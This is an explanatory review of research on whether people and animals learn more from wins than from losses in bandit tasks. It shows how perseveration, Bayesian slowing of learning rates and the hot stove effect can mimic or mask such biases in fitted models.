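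### People choosing between two options

In 2017, Lefebvre and colleagues fitted separate learning rates to people's choices in a simple two-option task. The rate was higher for better-than-expected outcomes than for worse-than-expected ones. The same year, Palminteri and colleagues showed people the outcomes of both the option they chose and the one they didn't. People had a confirmation bias, learning more from good outcomes of the chosen option and from bad outcomes of the other.

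In 2020, Chambon and colleagues mixed free choices with forced ones, in which the participant had to take a given option. The bias toward learning from good news appeared only after free choices. If good news were simply easier to learn from, the bias should have appeared after forced choices too. People therefore seem to overweight evidence that their own decision was right, and a single pair of learning rates for wins and losses describes them only when they choose for themselves.

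These results could also come from a habit of repeating choices, which keeps a person on a losing option whatever they have learned. Hoxha and colleagues cite an analysis of nine datasets on human reinforcement learning that allowed for both explanations. It found evidence of both a higher learning rate for positive prediction errors and a tendency to repeat choices regardless of outcome.

Some estimates of the bias are extreme. In *Modeling changes in probabilistic reinforcement learning during adolescence*, the fitted learning rate for negative errors was so small that the researchers also tested a model with the rate set to 0, which makes a delta-rule learner ignore losses. But the small rates were "not recoverable", meaning that fitting the model to simulated learners with known rates did not reliably return those rates. The estimates therefore can't distinguish people who ignored losses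 from people who learned from them slowly.

Individuals also differ in the direction of the bias. *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms* describes a 2012 study by Niv and colleagues in which people who learned more from negative errors tended to avoid risky options, while those who learned more from positive errors tended to seek them out.

The delta rule predicts this connection. Suppose one option always pays 0.5 and another pays 1 or 0 with equal probability. A learner values the sure option at 0.5 whatever its learning rates are. With rates of 0.3 for positive errors and 0.1 for negative ones, its estimate of the risky option settles around 0.75, so it prefers to gamble. If the rates are swapped, the estimate settles around 0.25 and it prefers the sure option. Risky choices are useful evidence because a habit of repeating choices wouldn't favour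 the gamble over the sure option. But they don't show a general bias towards wins, since some people preferred the gamble and others the sure option. The same work cites evidence from outside this kind of modelling that people learn faster from negative experiences and remember them for longer.

### Does the bias depend on how rich the setting is?

In theory, a learner should weight wins more heavily where rewards are scarce and losses more heavily where rewards are common. Mice in a task with five options partly matched this prediction. When rewards were scarce, their learning rate was higher for wins and lower for losses than when rewards were common. The learning rate for wins was about 10 times the rate for losses in the scarce setting and about twice the rate for losses in the rich one, so the bias toward wins shrank but did not reverse.

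That result hasn't held in every task where rewards are hard to get. *A reinforcement learning model with choice traces for a progressive ratio schedule* used a task where mice must press a lever more and more times for each reward. The researchers expected this task to resemble a scarce environment. But in 38 sessions with 13 mice, the ratio of the learning rates was only about 1.6, and it varied so much that equal rates were well within its range. A model with two learning rates fitted the choices no better than a model with one.

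The rats studied by Kalhan and colleagues were more sensitive to wins when they had recently won a lot, whether or not the levers were easy to tell apart. This is the reverse of what the theory recommends for a rich setting. But Kalhan and colleagues measured sensitivity to a win by whether the rat stayed on the same lever, and a rat that has recently won a lot is probably on the better lever, where it ought to stay.

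The most direct test in people also went against the theory. Gershman designed the experiments in *Do learning rates adapt to the distribution of rewards?* (2016) to test whether the asymmetry changes with the average reward. It hardly changed, and people mostly learned more from negative prediction errors than from positive ones, whether the average reward was high or low. Chambon and colleagues also varied how often the options gave rewards. Unlike Gershman, they found that people learned more from outcomes that confirmed a free choice, but this bias was also about the same at low and high reward rates.

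People may fail to adjust because they can't tell at the start of an experiment whether the options are rich or poor, and by the time they find out, they may have little left to learn. A fixed bias would then be a compromise between settings, like the one that evolved in simulated learners that had to play several kinds of game. But this can't explain why Gershman's participants and Chambon's had opposite biases.

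Foraging experiments test the asymmetry with less reliance on fitted models. *Sympathetic involvement in time-constrained sequential foraging* repeats a task from earlier work by Garrett and Daw, in which people decide which rewards are worth the time it takes to capture them. A forager who expects a rich environment should be choosier. Some participants moved from a poor environment to a rich one, and others moved the opposite way. Their behaviour changed more when conditions improved than when they got worse, in both the original experiment and the repeat.

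A learner whose estimate of the reward rate rises faster than it falls would behave this way. The difference is visible in participants' choices without fitting a learning rate, so it is some of the better evidence that people respond more to good news. But participants in this task estimate the reward rate of the whole environment, not of one option against another, and a person who is slow to notice a drop in that overall rate may still compare two arms without bias.

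### Which whole strategy do people use?

Two learning rates describe only part of how a person plays. Other researchers compare complete strategies, including the optimal policy and win-stay lose-shift, to see which best predicts each person's choices.

Steyvers, Lee and Wagenmakers (2008), in *A Bayesian analysis of human decision-making on bandit problems*, compared the optimal policy with three simpler strategies, using data from 451 people who played games of 15 trials with four arms. They allowed the optimal player to depart from the best choice on some fraction of trials, because people make slips. They also allowed each person to have their own prior, since someone who expects most arms to be good should explore more than someone who expects most to be bad.

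A person's prior can make them look as if they learn mainly from wins or mainly from losses. Suppose a player has one win and one loss on one arm, has never tried the other, and has one trial left. With a uniform prior, the player estimates each arm's chance of winning at 1/2. A pessimist, whose prior is equivalent to having already seen one win and three losses on each arm, estimates 2/6 for the tried arm and 1/4 for the untried arm, and stays. An optimist, whose prior is equivalent to three wins and one loss on each arm, estimates 4/6 and 3/4, and switches. Both update correctly, but the pessimist seems to have learned mainly from the win and the optimist mainly from the loss.

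Steyvers and colleagues found that people differed clearly in which strategy described them best and in the settings of that strategy. How people played also correlated with measures of general intelligence. *Where Do Human Heuristics Come From?* (2019) suggests one source of such differences. It treats people's strategies on a two-armed bandit as products of learning under a limit on complexity. The tighter the limit, the more a strategy relies on prior assumptions.

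The closest match to the 20-trial game is an experiment that the economists Hudja and Woods published in 2025. They recruited 215 American college students online, and each played 30 games for real money. The player drew tickets from two or three boxes, and a red ticket paid 50 cents. Players knew that every proportion of red tickets from 0 to 100% was equally likely, which gives the uniform prior. In some groups a game lasted exactly 25 rounds, and in others it had a 4% chance of ending after each round.

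The table shows how the players with two boxes and 25 rounds compared with the optimal player, according to Hudja and Woods. The last column is a new calculation from the win-stay lose-shift formulas given earlier. All figures leave out the first round.

| | Optimal player | People | Strict win-stay lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the better box | 80% | 70% | 69% |
| Changed boxes, rounds 2–10 | 24% | 20% | 42% |
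| Changed boxes, rounds 11–25 | 6% | 12% | 41% |

People found the better box about as often as a player who remembers only the last round, but they changed boxes far less often. They changed after 27% of losses and 7% of wins, so they were clearly not following win-stay lose-shift exactly.

People also switched at the wrong times. The optimal player switches only after losses. Based on its overall switching rate and a rough estimate of how often it loses, we can infer that it switches after more than half of its losses in rounds 2 to 10 and about a sixth of them later. People switched after 33% of their losses in the early rounds and 22% in the later ones. They therefore switched too rarely after losses when they still had time to benefit from trying the other box, and a little too often once they should have settled.

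People didn't make up for this by exploring in other ways. They chose a box with the lower expected reward on 19% of rounds, compared with 3% for the optimal player, but often because they stayed with a box that had disappointed them. When two boxes had the same estimated chance of paying, the optimal player would try the one it knew less about, except on the last round. In these ties, people who had not just drawn from the less familiar box picked it less than 20% of the time.

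Hudja and Woods also argue that people overreact to the latest outcome. Players were more likely to switch after a loss than after a win, even when a regression controlled for the total wins and losses on each box. But the regression gives each win and each loss a constant effect, so it can't fully capture the optimal player's threshold for leaving a box, and it could show the same apparent overreaction in an optimal player.

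### From win-stay lose-shift to inertia

To find how each person chose, Hudja and Woods first tried fourteen strategies that other researchers had suggested. They scored each strategy by how well it predicted the person's choices, with a penalty for every adjustable parameter.

One of the fourteen rules ranks the boxes by their wins minus D times their losses, where D can be anything from 0 to 3. This rule is the accumulator when D = 1 and the deterministic reward-only rule when D = 0. Even when Hudja and Woods compared it only with other rules that normally pick a definite box, it best described just 13 of the 215 people, and the optimal policy best described two. Rules that never change boxes, or change only after a run of losses, did much better.

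Strategies with some randomness in their choices fitted better still. At first, the best fit was a loose form of win-stay lose-shift, in which the player switches with one probability after a win and another after a loss. It best described 109 people, about half of the total. But those people switched less and less as a game went on, after both wins and losses, which a player who responds only to the last outcome would not do.

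Hudja and Woods therefore added three new strategies. One lets the switching probabilities in win-stay lose-shift fall during the game. In the other two, the player evaluates each box from its record and demands a premium for changing boxes. The "biased reinforcement learner" evaluates the boxes by the delta rule, while the "biased myopic" player calculates their expected rewards and may rate a box more highly if it has just won. Both choose by softmax. For example, if the inverse temperature is 5 and the premium is 0.2, a reinforcement learner who values both boxes equally stays on the current one 73% of the time.

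| Strategy that best described the player | Earlier strategies only | With the new strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay lose-shift with fixed probabilities | 109 | 5 |
| Win-stay lose-shift with falling probabilities | – | 10 |
| Reinforcement learning | 66 | 20 |
| Softmax on expected reward | 19 | 6 |
| Biased reinforcement learning | – | 91 |
| Biased myopic | – | 77 |
| Others | 21 | 6 |

Nearly all the people who had looked like win-stay lose-shift players fit another strategy better. The two strategies with a premium for switching were the best fit for 168 people, or 164 once Hudja and Woods added two more models from outside research on bandits.

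Hudja and Woods had designed the new strategies after seeing how these people behaved, which gave those strategies an unfair advantage. To check the result, they recruited 59 new players in 2024 for 40 shorter games with three boxes. The two biased strategies again best described most players (43 of 59), so the result doesn't depend on one group of players or one length of game.

Poor memory can't explain why so few people used a tally, because the screen showed how many red and blue tickets they had drawn from each box. Anyone could have followed the accumulator's rule by subtracting one number from the other, but people still stayed with the box they had last chosen more than its record justified. If they were saving effort, it must have been the effort of comparing the boxes or of changing their minds.

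The comparison also doesn't settle whether people learn more from wins than from losses. Its delta-rule learners have a single learning rate, so they can't learn at different speeds from wins and losses. Two of the earlier strategies could treat wins and losses unequally: the rule with the adjustable weight D, and a form of reinforcement learning that, like the urn, adds up wins and ignores losses. But neither included a premium for switching. A player with a strong positivity bias would stay on a losing box more often than a single learning rate predicts, and the delta-rule model could account for this only by giving that player such a premium. Some of the 91 people whom Hudja and Woods describe as biased reinforcement learners may therefore learn little from losses. Studies that fit two learning rates but leave out the habit of repeating choices can just as easily mistake that habit for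 learning little from losses.

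## Can a learner without the bias look biased?

A habit of repeating choices can look like a positivity bias if the researcher's model has no term for the habit. Katahira showed this in *The Statistical Structures of Reinforcement Learning with Asymmetric Value Updates* (2018) by simulating players who had the habit but learned at the same rate from wins and losses. When he fitted a model with separate learning rates for wins and losses and no term for habit, the estimated rate was higher for wins.

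### A habit that passes for a bias

Researchers usually model the habit with a choice trace, a running record of how often the player has recently picked each arm. After every trial, the chosen arm's trace C moves a fraction τ of the way to 1, and the other arm's trace moves the same fraction of the way to 0. The traces then enter the softmax formula beside the estimates:

P(1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q1 − Q2) − φ(C1 − C2)))

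A positive φ makes the player repeat choices and a negative φ makes them alternate. Outcomes have no effect on the traces.

Suppose a player learns at a rate of 0.3 from both wins and losses, with β = 5, τ = 0.5 and φ = 1.5. Both estimates start at 0.5 and both traces at 0. After one pull of arm 1, the habit contributes 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 in favour of staying. A win contributes another 5 × 0.15 = 0.75, so the player stays with probability 82%. A loss contributes −0.75, which cancels the habit and lowers the probability of staying to 50%.

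A second player has no habit and the same β, but a learning rate of 0.6 for wins and 0 for losses. A win raises the estimate to 0.8 and a loss leaves it at 0.5. This player also stays with probability 82% after a win and 50% after a loss, so the choice after one trial can't distinguish the player who ignores losses from the unbiased player with a habit.

A second pull of the same arm can distinguish the two players. Winning rather than losing the first pull raises the equal-rate player's final estimate by 0.21, whatever happens on the second. It raises the final estimate of the player who ignores losses by 0.30 if the second pull loses but only 0.12 if it wins, because with a high learning rate for wins, the second win replaces most of the old estimate. Katahira therefore proposed looking for this interaction between successive outcomes in people's choices, without fitting a learning model.

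### Fitting the habit and the bias together

A researcher can also fit both explanations at once. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, used a hybrid model with two learning rates to capture bias and a choice trace to capture habit. In their simulations, players with only a habit appeared biased when the model left out the choice trace, and players with only a bias appeared habitual when it used a single learning rate. The hybrid model recovered the true settings in both cases.

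They then ran an online experiment in which 143 people chose between two symbols at a time. Each pair appeared 24 times per session. In some pairs both symbols won half the time, in others one won 75% of the time and the other 25%, and in one pair the better symbol changed halfway through. Fits of the model without a habit showed a clear positivity bias when people saw only the chosen symbol's outcome, and a clear confirmation bias when they saw both. Both biases disappeared in fits of the hybrid model.

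When Sugawara and Katahira set τ to 1, so that habit depended only on the previous choice, some of the bias remained. It disappeared only when habit depended on older choices too. This may be why Palminteri and colleagues rejected habit as an explanation in 2017, since their version of it went back only one choice.

Sugawara and Katahira also reanalysed the data from that 2017 study, which had 20 people in each of its two experiments. The positivity bias disappeared, but the confirmation bias only shrank and remained statistically significant (p = 0.03). In data from the 2012 study by Niv and colleagues, in which people chose between safe and risky options, the fitted habit was close to zero. People learned more from losses than from wins, and this bias remained in the hybrid model. A real asymmetry can therefore still appear in the hybrid model, although this one was in the opposite direction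 to the positivity bias.

*Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2023), which Hoxha and colleagues cite, analyzed nine datasets covering 363 people from four published papers and reached a different conclusion. Adding a gradual habit to the model significantly reduced the estimated bias, but most of the individual experiments still showed one.

Both sides relied on the hybrid model to separate the habit from the bias. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2025), in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, found that it often fails to do so. They took ten experiments from the same four papers and fitted a model with a habit and equal learning rates to each person's choices. They then used the fitted models to simulate players with no bias, and fitted the hybrid model to the simulated choices. The fits showed a bias in nearly every experiment.

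One reason is that the experiments were too short. In simulations of one common design, the false bias shrank with more trials but remained significant until there were about 7,000. The ten experiments had between 96 and 720 trials per person. The usual fitting method added to the false bias. It gives strong habits a low prior probability, so it underestimated the habit and attributed some of the repetition to a bias.

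Averaging over many people does not remove the error, because a strong habit of repeating creates a much larger false bias than an equally strong habit of alternating. Vidal-Perez and colleagues simulated a population that alternated on average, and fitting the hybrid model still produced a positivity bias in the group as a whole.

They therefore asked whether the bias in each real experiment was larger than the false bias in their simulations of unbiased players. The table shows how many of the ten experiments showed a significant bias under the old method and under the new one. The relative measure divides the difference between the learning rates by their sum.

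| Measure of bias | Hybrid model, usual method | Comparison with unbiased players |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the rates | 6 | 5 |
| Relative difference | 8 | 4 |

Only three of the ten experiments passed the new test on both measures, including the 2017 experiment in which people saw both outcomes. Neither of Sugawara and Katahira's experiments passed on either measure, although they had by far the most participants. Across all ten experiments, the bias was still well above what a habit would produce (p < 0.001). So habit explains part of the measured bias, and possibly all of it in several experiments, but not all of it overall.

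Vidal-Perez and colleagues also checked Katahira's test for an interaction between successive outcomes. In an ordinary bandit with 25% and 75% arms, habits of every strength they tried produced the same interaction as a bias. The test can therefore find a bias where there is none, but this flaw does not weaken the result of Sugawara and Katahira, who used the test on their own data and found no bias.

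### A learning rate that falls

The simulated players in that comparison had constant learning rates, so it cannot rule out an explanation that does not involve habit. A Bayesian player learns quickly at first and then more and more slowly, and Godara shows that this slowing can also look like a bias.

Under a uniform prior, a player who has seen w wins in n observations of an arm estimates its win probability at (w + 1)/(n + 2). One more win changes this to (w + 2)/(n + 3). The increase is

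(w + 2)/(n + 3) − (w + 1)/(n + 2) = (n − w + 1) / ((n + 2)(n + 3))

After a win, the prediction error is 1 − (w + 1)/(n + 2) = (n − w + 1)/(n + 2). Dividing the increase in the estimate by this error gives a learning rate of 1/(n + 3). After a loss, the estimate falls by (w + 1)/((n + 2)(n + 3)) and the error is −(w + 1)/(n + 2), so the learning rate is again 1/(n + 3). The player is therefore a delta-rule learner with the same learning rate for wins and losses, which falls from 1/3 on the first observation to 1/4, 1/5 and so on.

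When Godara fitted constant learning rates to the choices of Bayes-optimal players, the fitted rates showed a confirmation bias as well as the positivity bias. He attributes both to how often the players switch arms. Biased learners and learners whose rates fall over time both switch less than a learner with equal, constant rates.

Godara's analysis covers a player who chooses between two equally good arms and sees both outcomes on every trial. A trial is bad if the chosen arm loses and the other arm would have won. For arms that win half the time, the table compares the typical gap between the player's two estimates with the change in that gap after one bad trial. The table's values are new calculations, based partly on Godara's formulas.

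| Learner | Typical gap between estimates | Change from one bad trial |
|---|---|---|
| Equal constant rates of 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Confirmation bias, rates of 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Bayesian, after 24 trials | 0.13 | 0.04 |

A learner with equal constant learning rates usually needs only one bad trial before the other arm looks better. The biased learner needs several in a row because its estimates for the two arms are far apart. The Bayesian learner also needs several because its estimates, though close together, hardly change with each trial.

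The Bayesian also tends to stay with an arm that was lucky early. Because this player has seen both arms equally often, the arm with more wins so far always has the higher estimate. The player has a reason to switch only when the two scores are tied. The chance of a tie is 50% after one trial, 27% after four and 11% after 24, so switches become rarer as the game goes on.

A model with constant learning rates cannot reproduce this pattern exactly, but a high rate for wins and a low rate for losses can partly substitute for a falling rate. The Bayesian player never leaves an arm straight after a win, so a high rate for wins rarely leads to a wrong prediction. A high rate for losses, however, predicts late switches that the player never makes.

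Godara also compared several models on the 2017 experiment in which people saw both outcomes. Lower scores are better in the last two columns, and the last one includes a penalty for each adjustable parameter.

| Model | Adjustable parameters | Misfit | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 1 | 9.48 | 22.13 |
| Equal constant rates | 2 | 9.12 | 24.59 |
| Confirmation bias | 3 | 6.89 | 23.31 |
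| Four separate learning rates | 5 | 6.14 | 28.17 |

The Bayesian model has the best average score after the penalty and best describes most participants. But it fits the choices less closely than the confirmation-bias model and ranks first only because it is simpler. The penalty is 3.18 points per parameter, the natural logarithm of 24, so each fit seems to have used only 24 choices. With more choices, a consistent advantage in fit would keep adding up while the penalty grew slowly, and the confirmation-bias model could easily score better. Godara does not conclude that people are Bayesian, but suggests that they may combine a bias with falling learning rates, in which case the usual method overstates the bias.

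Godara proposes separating the two explanations by testing what people believe about the arms at the end of the game. Suppose both arms win half the time. A Bayesian's estimates approach 0.5, but a player with confirmation bias and learning rates of 0.3 and 0.1 ends up with an estimate of around 0.75 for their favourite arm. The experimenter then teaches the player about a new arm that wins 60% of the time and offers a choice between it and the favourite. The Bayesian should take the new arm, and the biased player should keep the favourite.

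The result would depend on how the player learned about the new arm. A biased player who chose it freely would overrate it too, at about 0.82, and would take it just as the Bayesian does. Forced choices might avoid this, since Chambon and colleagues found no bias after them. A player might also keep choosing the old favourite out of habit, without overrating it.

Vidal-Perez and colleagues propose a test that avoids these problems. It uses four arms that pay varying amounts instead of a simple win or loss. Two arms have a high average payoff and two have a low one, and within each pair one arm's payoffs vary more than the other's. People first choose between high-paying and low-paying arms and see what both arms paid. They then choose, without feedback, between the two high-paying arms and between the two low-paying ones.

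A person with confirmation bias gives extra weight to the best payoffs of the arms they usually choose and the worst payoffs of those they usually reject, so they should prefer the more variable of the two high-paying arms and the less variable of the two low-paying ones. Someone who simply liked risk would choose the more variable arm in both pairs. Someone choosing out of habit would have no preference, because they will have chosen the arms in each pair about equally often. Someone whose learning rate falls over time should have no preference either, because a falling rate does not favour good payoffs over bad ones.

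### Learning rates that follow surprises

Learning rates can also change without falling steadily. Harada (2020), in *Learning From Success or Failure?*, let them depend on how surprising recent outcomes were. He used the Iowa Gambling Task, in which people make 100 choices among four decks of cards. Two decks always pay $100 but have a 50% chance of losing $250. The other two pay $50 with a 50% chance of losing $50, which makes them better on average.

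In a model with constant learning rates, the 113 students learned significantly more from positive prediction errors than from negative ones, even though the model included a term for repeating choices. Students with a stronger bias also earned less. Harada then let each learning rate move towards the size of the latest prediction error, so that players learned faster after a large surprise. This removed the bias, leaving the average rates for positive and negative errors almost the same.

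However, the model with constant learning rates described 55 people better and the one with changing rates 54, so Harada accepts that the bias may be real. He also allowed for habit crudely, by adding a fixed amount to a deck's value each time the player chose it, whereas Sugawara and Katahira used a separate trace that fades. The study does show that the measured bias depends heavily on what the researcher assumes about learning rates, but its task was quite unlike a two-armed bandit with wins and losses.

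### The hot stove effect

In all these cases, the researcher's model misdescribes how the player learns. But a player can also end up with distorted beliefs even if they learn correctly from everything they see, because their choices determine what they see.

A player who underestimates an arm stops pulling it and gets no more evidence that could correct the estimate, whereas a player who overestimates it keeps pulling and discovers the mistake. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but will never sit on a cold one either. They offered it as an alternative to the view that people and organisations are by nature risk-averse and resistant to change.

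Two trials are enough to produce the effect. Suppose a Bayesian player with a uniform prior pulls an arm that wins half the time, then pulls it again after a win or switches to the other arm after a loss. Two pulls of the first arm would give one of four equally likely pairs of outcomes. For each pair, the table shows this player's final estimate of the arm's win rate beside that of a player who always pulls it twice.

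| Outcomes the arm would give | Player who leaves after a loss | Player who always pulls twice |
|---|---|---|
| Win, win | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Win, loss | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Loss, win | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Loss, loss | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Average | 0.479 | 0.500 |

A player who leaves after a loss never sees the win that would have brought their estimate back to 1/2. They also miss the second loss that might have come instead, but this offsets only half of the effect of missing the win. Half of the players who follow this rule underestimate the arm and only a quarter overestimate it, although all of them weigh wins and losses correctly.

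For an arm that wins with probability p, leaving after a loss changes the average estimate by

(1 − p)(1 − 3p) / 12

This is negative for any arm that wins more than a third of the time. It is positive for worse arms, because a second pull would usually have lowered the estimate further. Under the uniform prior, the positive and negative changes cancel exactly. A Bayesian's estimates are therefore right on average over all the arms they might meet, even though they are too low on average for most individual arms.

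Le Mens and Denrell (2011) proved that systematically biased judgments can arise even in people who process their information perfectly and know how they came by it, if they seek information partly for the rewards it brings, as a bandit player does. Earlier explanations of this kind assumed that people were unaware that their experience was a biased sample. A bandit player could get a better estimate of the abandoned arm by pulling it again, but would have to give up some expected reward to do so.

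Denrell shows in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the effect remains even if players don't completely abandon an arm they think is worse, but only sample it less. Denrell also proves that most Bayesian learners in this setting underestimate an option's expected value.

Habits and falling learning rates make an unbiased learner look optimistic, whereas the hot stove effect makes one look pessimistic. This effect misleads researchers who use people's final beliefs or preferences to infer how they learn. A model that updates only the arm the player pulled already accounts for it. The effect disappears when players see both arms' outcomes, because they still see the wins of an arm they have stopped choosing.

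The hot stove effect can hide a real positivity bias. Vidal-Perez and colleagues simulated players who chose between a safe option worth 0 and a risky one that paid +1 or −1 with equal probability. A positivity bias makes the risky option look better than it is, but the players still preferred the safe option, as the hot stove effect would predict, unless their bias was stronger than people typically show.

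### A safe path and a risky one

With a safe option available, the mistake can become permanent. De Lara (2017), in *Rationally Biased Learning*, considers a traveller who can take a short path through grass that may hide a snake, or a long detour that is always safe. The safe option's payoff lies between the risky option's good and bad payoffs. If the traveller knew how likely the bad outcome was, they should avoid the grass whenever its probability was above

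(good payoff − safe payoff) / (good payoff − bad payoff)

A more harmful snake lowers this threshold, so caution can make sense even if snakes are rare. But De Lara's traveller doesn't know the probability and can learn about it only by walking through the grass. De Lara proves that a traveller who maximises expected reward and updates by Bayes' rule can end up overestimating the chance of the bad outcome and choosing the wrong path.

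In a numerical version of this problem, the safe option pays 0.55, the risky one pays 1 or 0, the prior on the risky option's chance of paying 1 is uniform, and each trial has a 10% chance of being the last. The optimal player tries the risky option first, because a good result would be useful on many later trials. If the first trial is a loss, the estimated chance of a win falls to 1/3 and trying again is no longer worthwhile. The player then takes the safe option on every remaining trial, because it learns nothing from that option that would change its choice.

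Suppose the risky option wins 80% of the time. One player in five loses on the first trial and never chooses it again, believing that the chance of losing is 67% when it is really 20%. An observer who knew the true odds might conclude that these players were overreacting to a single loss or clinging to the status quo, but they are following the best available strategy.

De Lara concludes that it can be rational to give more attention to bad outcomes than to good ones. This applies less directly to a bandit with two uncertain arms and a fixed number of trials, because a player who leaves one arm goes on learning about the other and may return if the other does badly. After one loss on the first arm and two on the second, for example, the estimates are 1/3 and 1/4, so the first arm looks better again and the player goes back and learns more about it. De Lara's result also concerns a player's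 final beliefs, not how they learn from each outcome. Bayes' rule gives the first loss no more weight than it would have given a win, so the proof does not support a higher learning rate for losses.
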